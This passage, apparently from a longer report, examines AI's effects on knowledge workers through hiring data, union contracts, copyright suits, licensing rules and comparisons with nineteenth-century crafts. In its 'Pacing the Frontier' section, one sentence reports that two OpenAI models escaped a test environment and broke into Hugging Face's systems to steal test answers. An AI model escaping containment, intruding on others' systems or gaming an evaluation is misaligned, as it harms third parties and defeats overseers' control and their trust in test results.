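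Seniority has not protected everyone. Rajpal cites a study of an online marketplace in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings after ChatGPT appeared, and experienced, highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest. Employers may be paying senior staff for their knowledge of the firm's systems, customers and past mistakes, whereas even experienced freelancers often bring only their craft skills.

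Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgment about whether AI is the cause, but it is too cautious about young workers. Their shortfall in jobs exposed to AI has grown with almost every new release of the data, and people who miss their first job in an occupation may find it hard to enter later.

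### Why total employment has held up

Novices gained most from AI in the call centre, yet customer support is one of the occupations in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found young people's employment falling. Both can be true, because if a novice resolves 30 per cent more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, a company needs 23 per cent fewer hours from novices (1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77). Cheaper support would have to attract many more customers to keep all the novices employed. Demand has held up better in software, where SIEPR reports that online job advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026.

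Across the whole economy, AI has had little visible effect on the number of jobs. At the ADP firms, total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. According to SIEPR, unemployment rates since 2022 have risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many had gained workers as had lost them. One reason is that people under 26 make up less than a tenth of the ADP workforce, so their losses barely show in the total. Another is that many firms are still trying AI out in one or two departments.

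Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) gives a more general reason, taken largely from the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Most jobs are bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together, so a machine can take over one task without taking the job. The magazine's main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet there is a shortage of radiologists.

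Hinton was more accurate about the machines' abilities than about radiologists' jobs. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. But radiologists also compare scans with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, talk to other doctors and sign the reports. An ageing population needs more scans every year, and the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility for them. The argument about bundles of tasks applies less well to a junior analyst, whose job may consist mainly of the reading, and hardly at all to freelancers, whose clients were already buying the tasks one by one.

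## How knowledge workers have responded to AI, 2023–2026

Craft workers who faced a new method usually followed one of three policies, which the American labour economist Sumner Slichter named in 1941. Obstruction meant blocking the method, competition meant undercutting it by accepting less, and control meant accepting it in return for a say over who did the work and on what terms. Knowledge workers have tried all three with AI, and those with a union or a licence have gained the most. Most knowledge workers have neither, so much of their response has been private, and some of it secret.

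### Screenwriters

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Pay and staffing were the larger issues, but the contract that ended the strike also had terms on AI, which the WGA explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members updated in November 2026.

- AI cannot be a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that writers are hired to produce.
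- If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI script to work on, it cannot pay only a rewrite fee. It has to treat the writer as the first author.
- The company must tell a writer when material it hands over came from AI.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot insist on it.

The second term prevents studios from applying the Babbage principle, because a studio that generates a draft and hires a writer to correct it saves nothing on the writer's pay. Studios can still generate as many scripts as they like, so the term would protect writers much less if studios could film generated scripts unchanged, although separate staffing rules would still protect some television jobs.

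The 2026 contract kept all of this and added one requirement. A company that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. According to the WGA summary of the deal, the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, "including any remuneration for writers". This does not entitle writers to payment. Studios normally own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so without the notice writers might never learn that their work had been licensed.

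Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGAE, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). It runs for four years, until May 2030, which is a long time to keep terms that the union wrote mostly with the AI of 2023 in mind. The union focused more on its health fund than on AI. The fund was short of money, partly because the industry had shrunk and there were fewer writing jobs, and the union won at least $321 million in extra contributions.

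The terms apply only to work under the guild's contract, so copywriters, novelists and people who write for websites do not benefit from them. Neither do screenwriters who cannot find work, because the contract covers writers only once they have a job.

### Actors

Actors are at the edge of knowledge work, but their union, SAG-AFTRA, has negotiated the most detailed AI terms of any union. It struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. Much of its 2026 agreement closes gaps in those rules, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes. A replica that a producer builds from ordinary footage now has the same protection as one built from a body scan. Producers could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another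 language without consent, but they will need it for productions that start filming from July 2027. During a strike, they cannot use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.

The harder problem was the "synthetic", an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not a copy of anyone. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, whose creators introduced her as an AI actress in 2025. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, people expected the actors' union to demand that any producer using a synthetic pay what a human would have earned for the part into a fund. Two studio sources said this "Tilly Tax" was out of the question.

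The studios agreed instead not to give a synthetic performer a role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value", which the contract does not define. They must show that value relative to both the actor in person and a digital replica of the actor. They must also notify the union and bargain with it, and if they break these promises, an arbitrator can award damages larger than the actor's lost pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers.

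He may be right as long as synthetics are rare. The tax would have cancelled the saving on every part automatically, but the union now has to argue each case before an arbitrator, relying only on that phrase. A producer who loses could pay more than the tax, but one who wins pays nothing.

Screen Daily reports that 91.4 per cent of the votes were in favour. Molly Se-kyung, citing Deadline, puts turnout at 19.25 per cent, which means about 18 per cent of eligible members voted yes. Video game performers had held a separate strike for almost a year, with AI as the main issue in dispute. PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement* reports that the performers won rules on consent and disclosure for replicas, and the right to suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike.

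Union coverage is weakest for low-budget productions. When a major studio makes a "vertical program", a very short drama for phones, pay is negotiable and many of the usual terms do not apply. The union may ask for talks once a studio makes these programs on more than an experimental scale. If the talks fail, it may publish recommendations for people negotiating on their own. Similarly, the London tailors had good terms in the best shops while contractors built up a trade outside them.

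### Newsrooms

Journalists who won contract terms on AI have also had to enforce them. Politico's contract required management to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools, bargain over them and keep a human in charge of the output. In 2024 the company launched two tools without meeting these requirements. One published live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for paying subscribers. The PEN Guild represents about 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. It began filing grievances in August 2024.

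On 26 November 2025, an arbitrator ruled for Politico's journalists in their dispute over the company's AI tools (NewsGuild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025). According to the union, AI-generated summaries had appeared near the top of the homepage without any human editing (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, 2025). The company eventually agreed to shut down both tools, according to a later union announcement, *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

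This is the clearest case of knowledge workers getting an employer to withdraw an AI tool, but the ruling was about procedure. A publisher that gave notice, bargained in good faith and put an editor in charge could have launched the same two products. The ruling also took fifteen months, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

Newspapers have also used AI to rewrite journalists' own articles. Phillips, in *AI, meet CBA*, relays a report that Kristine Sherred of the Tacoma *News Tribune* found a colleague's feature republished in choppy prose without the colleague's name. McClatchy, the paper's owner, had put it through a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that rewrites articles for different lengths and audiences. The colleague still had a job and had lost no skill, but had no say over the new version. Sherred's union has made AI a central issue in its contract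 campaign. Staff at the *Philadelphia Inquirer* approved a three-year contract that limits the paper's use of AI (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*).

Most local journalists in the United States are freelancers or work at papers without a union, so they have no contract to enforce.

### Lawsuits and bans

Writers and artists have tried to obstruct AI mainly by challenging the use of their work as training data. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, and the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI that December. The central question is whether training an AI system counts as "fair use", the copying that American copyright law allows without permission. In October 2026 the writers' guilds joined the unions of actors, directors and musicians in a brief supporting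 the *Times*, according to the Writers Guild of America.

Judges have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. One held that Ross Intelligence could not rely on fair use when it used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Another ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had broken the law by building a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

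The Anthropic settlement was the largest in the history of American copyright, but it did not remove any of the models that compete with authors from use. Authors received a one-off payment, which many had to share with their publishers. The settlement excluded authors whose books were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. If courts ultimately reject fair use, AI companies will need licences, which would raise their costs and provide income to copyright owners, many of which are publishers and studios. Copyright protects an illustrator's pictures but not their style, so a client who asks an image generator for something in an artist's style may deprive that artist of a commission without copying any of their pictures.

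Some editors have refused AI work. *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because machine-written stories were swamping it, and reopened several weeks later with a ban on them. A ban like this protects the few story slots in one magazine, and it works only if the editors can recognise machine-written stories, which has become much harder since 2023.

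### Work reserved by licence

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for help with notes. They may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material.

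Some chatbots had given troubled people dangerous advice, and the ban protects clients from products that pose as therapists. It also protects therapists' jurisdiction, but it leaves out people who cannot afford a therapist or get an appointment. Many of them will probably confide in a general-purpose chatbot anyway, and no therapist will see the conversation.

Utah has used the same power over licensing to let AI prescribe medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another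 company's system to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

As late as 2022, the doctor's monopoly on prescribing looked like the strongest defence any knowledge worker had. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing starts with simple cases, which are the easiest professional work to hand over, and reduces the doctor's role as evidence builds up. Five hundred cases is fairly little evidence. Even if none of them went seriously wrong, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. That rate is probably tolerable for skin creams, but it would not be for heart drugs.

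The Utah system makes the decision itself, unlike the hospitals and nurses to whom doctors used to delegate. The physicians who check it have a role only as long as the state requires one. Other doctors in Utah are not involved, although acne is a common reason for patients to visit them and provides some of their easier income.

### Correcting the machine, or selling without it

Most translators and illustrators are freelancers, who have no employer to bargain with and need no licence to work. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024 and received about 800 replies. Thirty-six per cent of the translators and 26 per cent of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent of the translators and 37 per cent of the illustrators said it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance are more likely to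 answer such a survey, so the true shares may have been lower at the time, but image generators and machine translation have improved considerably since.

Most translators have responded with what Slichter would have called competition, accepting post-editing work at the lower rates agencies pay for it. In December 2025 French translators' groups protested that Harlequin's French publisher was dropping its regular translators and sending books to an agency that combined machine translation with human correction. The publisher replied that it was only running tests, that sales were falling, and that the agency employed experienced translators. Both accounts may be accurate. A translator who accepts the lower rate keeps some income and some practice, but makes it a little harder for the next one to refuse, just as tailors who took piecework home made it harder for the flints to hold out.

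Illustrators and designers have found similar work repairing botched AI logos and pictures. Clients often expect to pay little because they think the job is nearly finished, even when it would be quicker to start again. The screenwriters' 2026 contract partly addresses this problem by setting a higher minimum fee for "page-one" rewrites, in which a writer replaces nearly all of an existing script. The minimum is $57,500 for a high-budget film. This prices heavy correction above light correction, though the fee was not designed with AI in mind. Freelance translators in the United States would find it difficult to set a similar minimum because competition law generally treats independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel.

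The other course is to sell the work as human-made. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that members can put on their books. The author's word is the only guarantee. Human work can probably command some premium, since the experiments that Rajpal cites found that people pay less for work made with AI even when it is just as good. But the premium lasts only while buyers believe the label, and it is likely to go mainly to well-known people. London's West End tailors kept an "honourable" trade alive in the same way after 1834, but most journeymen worked outside it. Translators of instruction manuals have no equivalent market, because buyers don't care who translated the manual.

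### Hidden use and mixed feelings

Many employees have used AI at work without telling anyone. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people between December 2024 and January 2025. The participants worked in law, data science, management, research and creative fields, and used generative AI at least weekly. Earlier research had attributed this secrecy to shame or a wish for status. These workers also took pride in it, because they thought only someone who knew the subject well could remove every sign of AI from a piece of work.

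In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52 per cent of AI users were reluctant to admit to using it for their most important work, and 53 per cent of those who used it for important tasks worried that it made them look replaceable. Xia and colleagues seem to misquote the survey when they report that 53 per cent of employees do not tell their employers about using AI. The survey's own figures are more informative because they include a motive for hiding it. Taylor's workmen hid how fast they could work so that managers would not cut the rate. An analyst who uses AI to finish a report in an hour and hands it in the next day does something very similar, and keeps the time saved until the employer finds out.

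When workers hide how they use AI, their colleagues cannot learn their methods. Interviewees said they learned most about AI from each other. Beginners presumably lose most, because they see polished work and cannot tell how much of it a person did. Xia and colleagues excluded anyone whose employer banned AI, though these workers have the most reason to hide their use.

Writers' feelings about AI are more mixed than public debate suggests. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers and measured separately how far each saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills and relying more on other people, but were less satisfied. Writers who saw it as a collaborator reported being more productive and happier with their work, but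 doing less to maintain their skills. Those who scored high on both measures reported maintaining their skills and being productive, although the sense of rivalry still made their work less enjoyable.

Varanasi and colleagues conclude that writers need a lot of both, and suggest that designers build some friction into AI tools. Their evidence is too thin to support that advice. It comes from one survey taken at one time, which can't rule out that writers who already cared about their skills were quicker to see AI as a rival. The survey also relied on writers' reports of what they do to maintain their skills, without testing how well they write, and it excluded anyone who had already left the profession.

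### Programmers

Programmers have argued about AI in public more than any other group, mostly with each other. In November 2023 the programmer James Somers wrote in *The New Yorker* that he wanted to write a eulogy for coding, because knowledge that had taken him years to acquire was becoming easy to obtain. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting AI-written code without really reading it. Some programmers regard this as the end of the craft. Others reply that the craft was always in deciding what to build, and that typing the code was the tedious part.

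Programmers' argument over AI is partly about which part of the job they liked. It also depends on whether someone who no longer writes code can still judge it. The experiments on that question have been short, and their results conflict.

Programmers' most organised response came from unpaid volunteers. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022. The following May, the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts on suspicion of AI authorship, saying that such suspicions were often wrong. Many moderators went on strike in June 2023 and returned in August, after the company agreed with them on what would count as evidence. But programmers began taking their questions to AI systems instead, and the number of new questions on the site collapsed. A few open-source projects, in which volunteers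 write software that anyone may use, have banned AI-written code, beginning with the operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD in 2024. Such projects can accept slower progress, and their members work on them largely for the craft.

Very few programmers in American companies belong to a union, because high pay, company shares and decades of easy job changes gave them little reason to organise. One of the first AI agreements in the industry, at Microsoft's games subsidiary ZeniMax in December 2023, covered about 300 game testers and required the company to give notice and bargain when AI might affect their work. The graduates whom firms are not hiring now have the most reason to organise, but they have no workplace to organise in, and union contracts in these occupations protect only people who already have jobs.

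### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy of the list had 1,134 signatures, and a later count by the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

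The signatories wanted to be able to slow the automation of their own occupation, AI research, but their stated motive was safety. In the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warn that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and do not mention employment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter came shortly after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

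akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the day of publication, includes comments from 70 of the signatories. Nearly all of these are also about losing control of AI, misuse, or competition between companies and countries. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic includes labour markets in a list of risks, and a few others mention economic shocks. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, comes closest to describing a change in his own job. A year earlier he wrote his own code, and now he instructs Claude, which writes the code and runs the experiments. He expects this to continue, possibly until AI development needs almost no human input, and he does not think the world is ready for that.

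The signatories may not have given their real reasons, since a slower pace would keep human researchers necessary for longer. But many of them hold shares that would lose value if their companies slowed down. Their employers also supported the letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, whereas in a dispute over who does the work the employer is normally the opponent.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. About 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of publication, according to a rough count based on LinkedIn employee numbers. The share was nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind, and Mowshowitz found the absence of Elon Musk's xAI conspicuous. In November Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before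 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The writers, translators and programmers whose work existing models already do had no part in the letter, and a pause in building new models would leave the existing ones in use.

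## Arguments for and against the comparison

Most popular books on automation include a short chapter of history. The usual account is that machines destroyed some jobs, created others, and had left most people better off by the middle of the nineteenth century. Schneider and Vipond (2023) object in *The Past and Future of Work* that these chapters leave out the lasting damage to particular workers, families and places. But a fuller history of weavers and shoemakers helps us understand AI's effects on work only if the old cases resemble the new one in relevant ways, and scholars disagree about which ways are relevant.

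### Choosing a precedent

A recent episode is normally the better guide because more of the background has stayed the same, which would make the office computer the obvious precedent for AI. Schneider and Vipond answer that the recent past misleads when the coming change is much larger than anything in it. They argue that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the preceding decades and modern statistical methods would still have failed to predict the next hundred years. They think the First Industrial Revolution may have displaced workers on a scale not seen since, whereas computers have mostly helped people do their jobs. They also point out that historians can follow the workers' children only in old episodes, because recent ones are not finished.

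An economist in 1750 could not have predicted the factory from either the recent or the distant past, since neither contained anything similar. This example therefore weakens the case for the comparison. If AI is as new as the factory was, 1800 may be no better a guide than 1980. Choosing a period for the scale of its job losses also assumes that AI will cause losses on that scale, which is what people are trying to learn from history. The argument for studying finished episodes is stronger, because nobody could have seen from one year's figures that English bootmaking was closing to young workers.

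Historians tend to study trades that collapsed, so a prediction about office work based only on weavers and shoemakers will probably be too gloomy.

### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson explain why a machine can raise output per worker and still hurt workers. An employer hires and pays according to how much one more worker would add to output. Suppose ten packers each pack 100 boxes a day, and the firm buys a machine that packs 5,000 a day with two attendants. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 2,500, but a third attendant would add almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to hire one or to raise the pay of the other two.

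Workers can still gain if lower costs make the industry grow, or if related industries hire, as weaving did when spinning became cheap. New tasks help workers more. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the wider prosperity after about 1850 partly to railways and heavy industry, which needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. They add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains, and that by then more men could vote and unions could bargain.

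Acemoglu and Johnson draw a warning from this. They argue that American firms have used digital technology since about 1980 mainly to automate, and that many workers' real wages have fallen. AI could extend that pattern and make it cheaper to monitor people at work. They also think it is feasible for firms to use AI to give workers better information for solving problems, and they insist that the outcome is a choice.

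New tasks and bargaining power arrived together after 1850, so the British record cannot show how much each contributed. The weavers are weaker evidence about automation than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest, because much of the fall in their pay came before power looms were common. They are better evidence about bargaining power, because they lost most of their pay, with machinery playing little part, in a trade that anyone could enter and few could leave. Employers make most of the choices about technology. Record-playback machine tools would have left control with the machinist, but the companies and the Air Force funded the alternative.

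### Expert work and routine work

Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, with opposite results for employment and pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, report that between 1980 and 2018 the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

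Autor and Thompson explain the difference between accounting and inventory clerks by which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people could do. Inventory clerks lost pricing and record-keeping, the hard part of the job, and kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. The same pattern appears across 303 occupations. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson 2026), an essay applying the argument to AI, reports that wages rose by 18 per cent where the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations. Employment fell as required expertise rose.

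Suppose, with invented figures to illustrate the mechanism, that a client's yearly accounts take 10 hours, 4 of judgment and 6 of data entry, and that each bookkeeper does both. A town has 100 bookkeepers earning £20 an hour. It also has several hundred people who earn £12 an hour elsewhere and could do the data entry but not the judgment work. Software then automates one of the two parts, and clients get the whole saving. Demand is "strong" if each 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by 1.2 per cent, and "weak" if the rise is 0.8 per cent.

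| Software takes | Hours left | Pay, strong demand | Jobs, strong demand | Pay, weak demand | Jobs, weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | £20 | 100 | £20 | 100 |
| The judgment | 6 | £12 | 204 | £12 | 136 |
| The data entry | 4 | £23 | 100 | £16 | 100 |

If the software takes over the judgment, existing bookkeepers lose 40 per cent of their hourly pay, and newcomers get jobs. If it takes over the data entry, existing bookkeepers' pay rises only if clients end up spending more on accounts in total. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that clients do. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because employers had all the accounting they wanted.

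Autor and Thompson use software engineers as an example for AI. Automation relieves senior engineers of routine debugging and gives them more time for design, but it takes over basic programming, which was the most expert work junior engineers did. They therefore expect junior pay to fall, while junior employment may rise as people with less technical skill enter the field. So far, however, payroll records show that firms have hired fewer young people in the most exposed occupations. The McKay stitcher likewise let poor men's sons into American shoemaking while the number of jobs fell.

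Their framework seems better at predicting who can enter a job than how many jobs will be left. It works well for taxi drivers. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports that their numbers rose by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020 while their pay stagnated. Technology made the job easier to enter, but every extra trip still needed a driver.

### If labour stops being scarce

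Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks workers may not recover as they did after the Industrial Revolution. His reason, quoted in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, is that artificial general intelligence "would be capable of performing any cognitive task". Workers recovered in the nineteenth century because there was always other work that machines could not do. If an AI system can do an hour of an analyst's work for £2, an employer who trusts it will not pay a person much more than £2 for that hour, and the same applies to any new task the analyst takes up. In a letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work of labour there would be "no demand for labor".

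Autor and Thompson take seriously the possibility that labour could lose its scarcity. Workers receive about 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce, and most people would have nothing to sell if labour were no longer scarce. But Autor and Thompson are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Korinek's argument is the most serious objection to the comparison, but it may apply only later. The older cases remain relevant while important tasks still need people.

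Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a speed that people and organisations set. For example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They see obstacles as problems to work on, so they would ask how to make the trials faster.

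On this view the craft cases should still be useful, because factories also spread firm by firm as owners reorganised the work. But the same cases suggest that a slow employer protects its staff only until a faster one undercuts it, unless the law keeps the faster one out. London's best tailoring shops barely reorganised, but contractors built a separate trade around them and took the customers.

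Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, acknowledges that AI could hollow out some jobs, gradually reshape others and create new ones at the same time.

### The reading on the left

Writers on the labour left make the strongest claim of continuity. In Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely begins with Babbage, who valued machines partly as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". Following the scholar Meredith Whittaker, he links Babbage's ideas about supervision to methods that planters had used on enslaved people. Lovely argues that employers want automation both to save money and to weaken workers' bargaining power, and he expects them to replace people wherever they can. He cites a 2025 survey in which more than 40 per cent of large employers planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation.

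Lovely also notes that investors value OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $140 million or more per employee, against at most about $30 million for the most valuable companies of recent decades. These valuations mostly reflect expected future profits and are little evidence of whose work has gone. His argument about motives has the same problem as Marglin's account of the factory, because an employer who only wanted to save money would often buy the same machine.

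Nuno Teles expects AI to reduce pay and skill more than employment. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), he recalls earlier predictions of mass unemployment, including a 2013 estimate that computers could threaten 47 per cent of American jobs. When unemployment did rise, he writes, recessions caused it. He then cites Marx's reply to economists who thought that building machines would re-employ the people they displaced. Marx argued that an employer buys a machine only if making it takes less labour than it saves. If a machine takes 1,000 hours to build and saves 3,000, building it can replace at most a third of the lost work, and replacing the rest depends on new investment. Spending on data centres now provides that investment, so Teles thinks AI may be creating more jobs than it destroys.

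Total employment has held up, as Teles would predict. The evidence for falling pay is weaker. Translators and other freelancers have lost income, but the large Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings.

### Speed

How fast a new method spreads largely determines whom it harms. If working lives last forty years and a trade has equal numbers of workers of every age, it can shrink by a quarter in ten years just by not hiring. The old jobs in English bootmaking disappeared more slowly than that, so established men could stay. But in the United States, the McKay stitcher drove many shoemakers out of the trade.

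There is a good case that AI will spread faster than either. Nobody has to build a mill, a firm with an internet connection can start the same day, and a better model can replace the old one without new equipment. However, Schneider and Vipond point out that sailing ships lasted long into the age of steam, and that water power was a major source of energy for American factories until the end of the nineteenth century. Firms may likewise keep older software and habits for decades.

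So far, employers have mostly stopped hiring beginners and kept their existing staff, which looks more like what happened to the English bootmakers than to the American shoemakers. Freelancers are the exception, because clients can drop them between jobs.

### One trade or many

A power loom could only weave, but the same AI system can draft a contract, translate a manual and write a program. A translator who retrains as a copywriter may therefore face competition from the same system again. Autor and Thompson also think that AI removes an old limit on automation. Programmers used to have to spell out every rule, but people cannot state the rules for much of what they do well. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell". AI systems learn from examples instead, so an AI company can train on finished work, whereas Taylor needed stopwatches and written instructions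 to extract what machinists knew.

Yet earlier technologies were general too. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, groups AI with electricity and the internet, both of which changed most kinds of work. Autor and Thompson themselves reject the idea that automation used to move predictably from simple to skilled work, since industrial machines ruined skilled artisans while leaving simple work to people. But their point about machines that learn from examples still holds. If a machine doesn't need rules, it is much harder to name a neighbouring occupation that is safe.

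### Power, savings and licences

Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law restricted unions for much of the weavers' decline. Today's knowledge workers can vote and join unions, and many have savings that let them turn down bad terms for a while. Professionals also sit on the boards that set the rules of their work. These advantages matter, and the screenwriters won their contract by organising.

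The London tailors had a fund and a strong organisation, but they lost as soon as employers could find other workers. Most knowledge workers are less strongly organised than the tailors were. Savings can support workers until their work returns, but they were little help to American shoemakers, whose trade did not recover. Graduates looking for a first job usually have no savings, contract or seat on a board.

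Licensing is harder for an employer to get around, and the law usually holds a person responsible when something goes wrong. But that person need not be the one who does the work now. Autor argues that AI could let people with less training make decisions that doctors, lawyers and other elite experts now keep to themselves. He and Thompson give the example of nurse practitioners who use AI to diagnose, whose pay could rise while doctors' pay fell. They expect "medical guilds" to resist. If legislators agree to the change, a hospital could meet every legal requirement and still pay for less training, much as Babbage advised. Legislators can also remove the protection altogether, as Parliament did with apprenticeship in 1814.

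Licensing also has drawbacks for people outside the profession. Rural patients who cannot see a specialist might benefit greatly from a nurse with a good diagnostic system. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo to the public's detriment. But a licence is sometimes the only reason anyone checks the machine's output.

### Demand

Cheap yarn made cotton a huge industry. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, cotton grew from about 1 per cent of Britain's national income in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813. Knowledge work might grow as strongly. Many people go without legal advice or have to wait to see a doctor, and demand for software has risen for decades as software became cheaper to make.

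However, growth in output helps workers only if they still do part of the work. Weavers prospered in the 1790s because each extra pound of yarn still had to be woven by hand. If AI did 90 per cent of the work on a contract, lawyers would be in the same position as the tailor who kept only the skilled hours on each coat, and clients would have to buy ten times as many contracts to keep them as busy as before. Demand for some knowledge work is also limited. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, and cheaper reports would not give managers more time to read.

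### The next occupation

The best argument for optimism is that people have always been bad at imagining new jobs. Few farmers in 1900 could have foreseen software engineers. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, and they call it a fallacy to assume that there is a limited amount of new expertise for people to master.

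Spinners, the usual example of displaced workers who found other work, are a weaker example than they seem. Schneider and Vipond cite research finding that hand spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, and that few of the lost jobs had been replaced even by the 1830s. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose by about 76,000 between 1788 and 1806. Even if every new weaver had been a spinner, most of the hundreds of thousands of women who lost spinning work must have found other work or stopped earning. Historians long overlooked these women, partly because unemployment counts covered men.

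Autor and Thompson also concede that new work typically goes to different people. Displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and radiologists whom AI outperforms at diagnosis probably won't become AI researchers. When telephone operators lost their jobs, the new work likewise went to younger women. Korinek goes further, suggesting that AI may be able to do the new jobs as well. In the short term, he suggests training people for work that depends on human contact, such as childcare, psychotherapy and religious counselling. That is plausible, but the range of work is narrow for the number of people who might need it, and much of it pays badly.

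### Who gained and who paid

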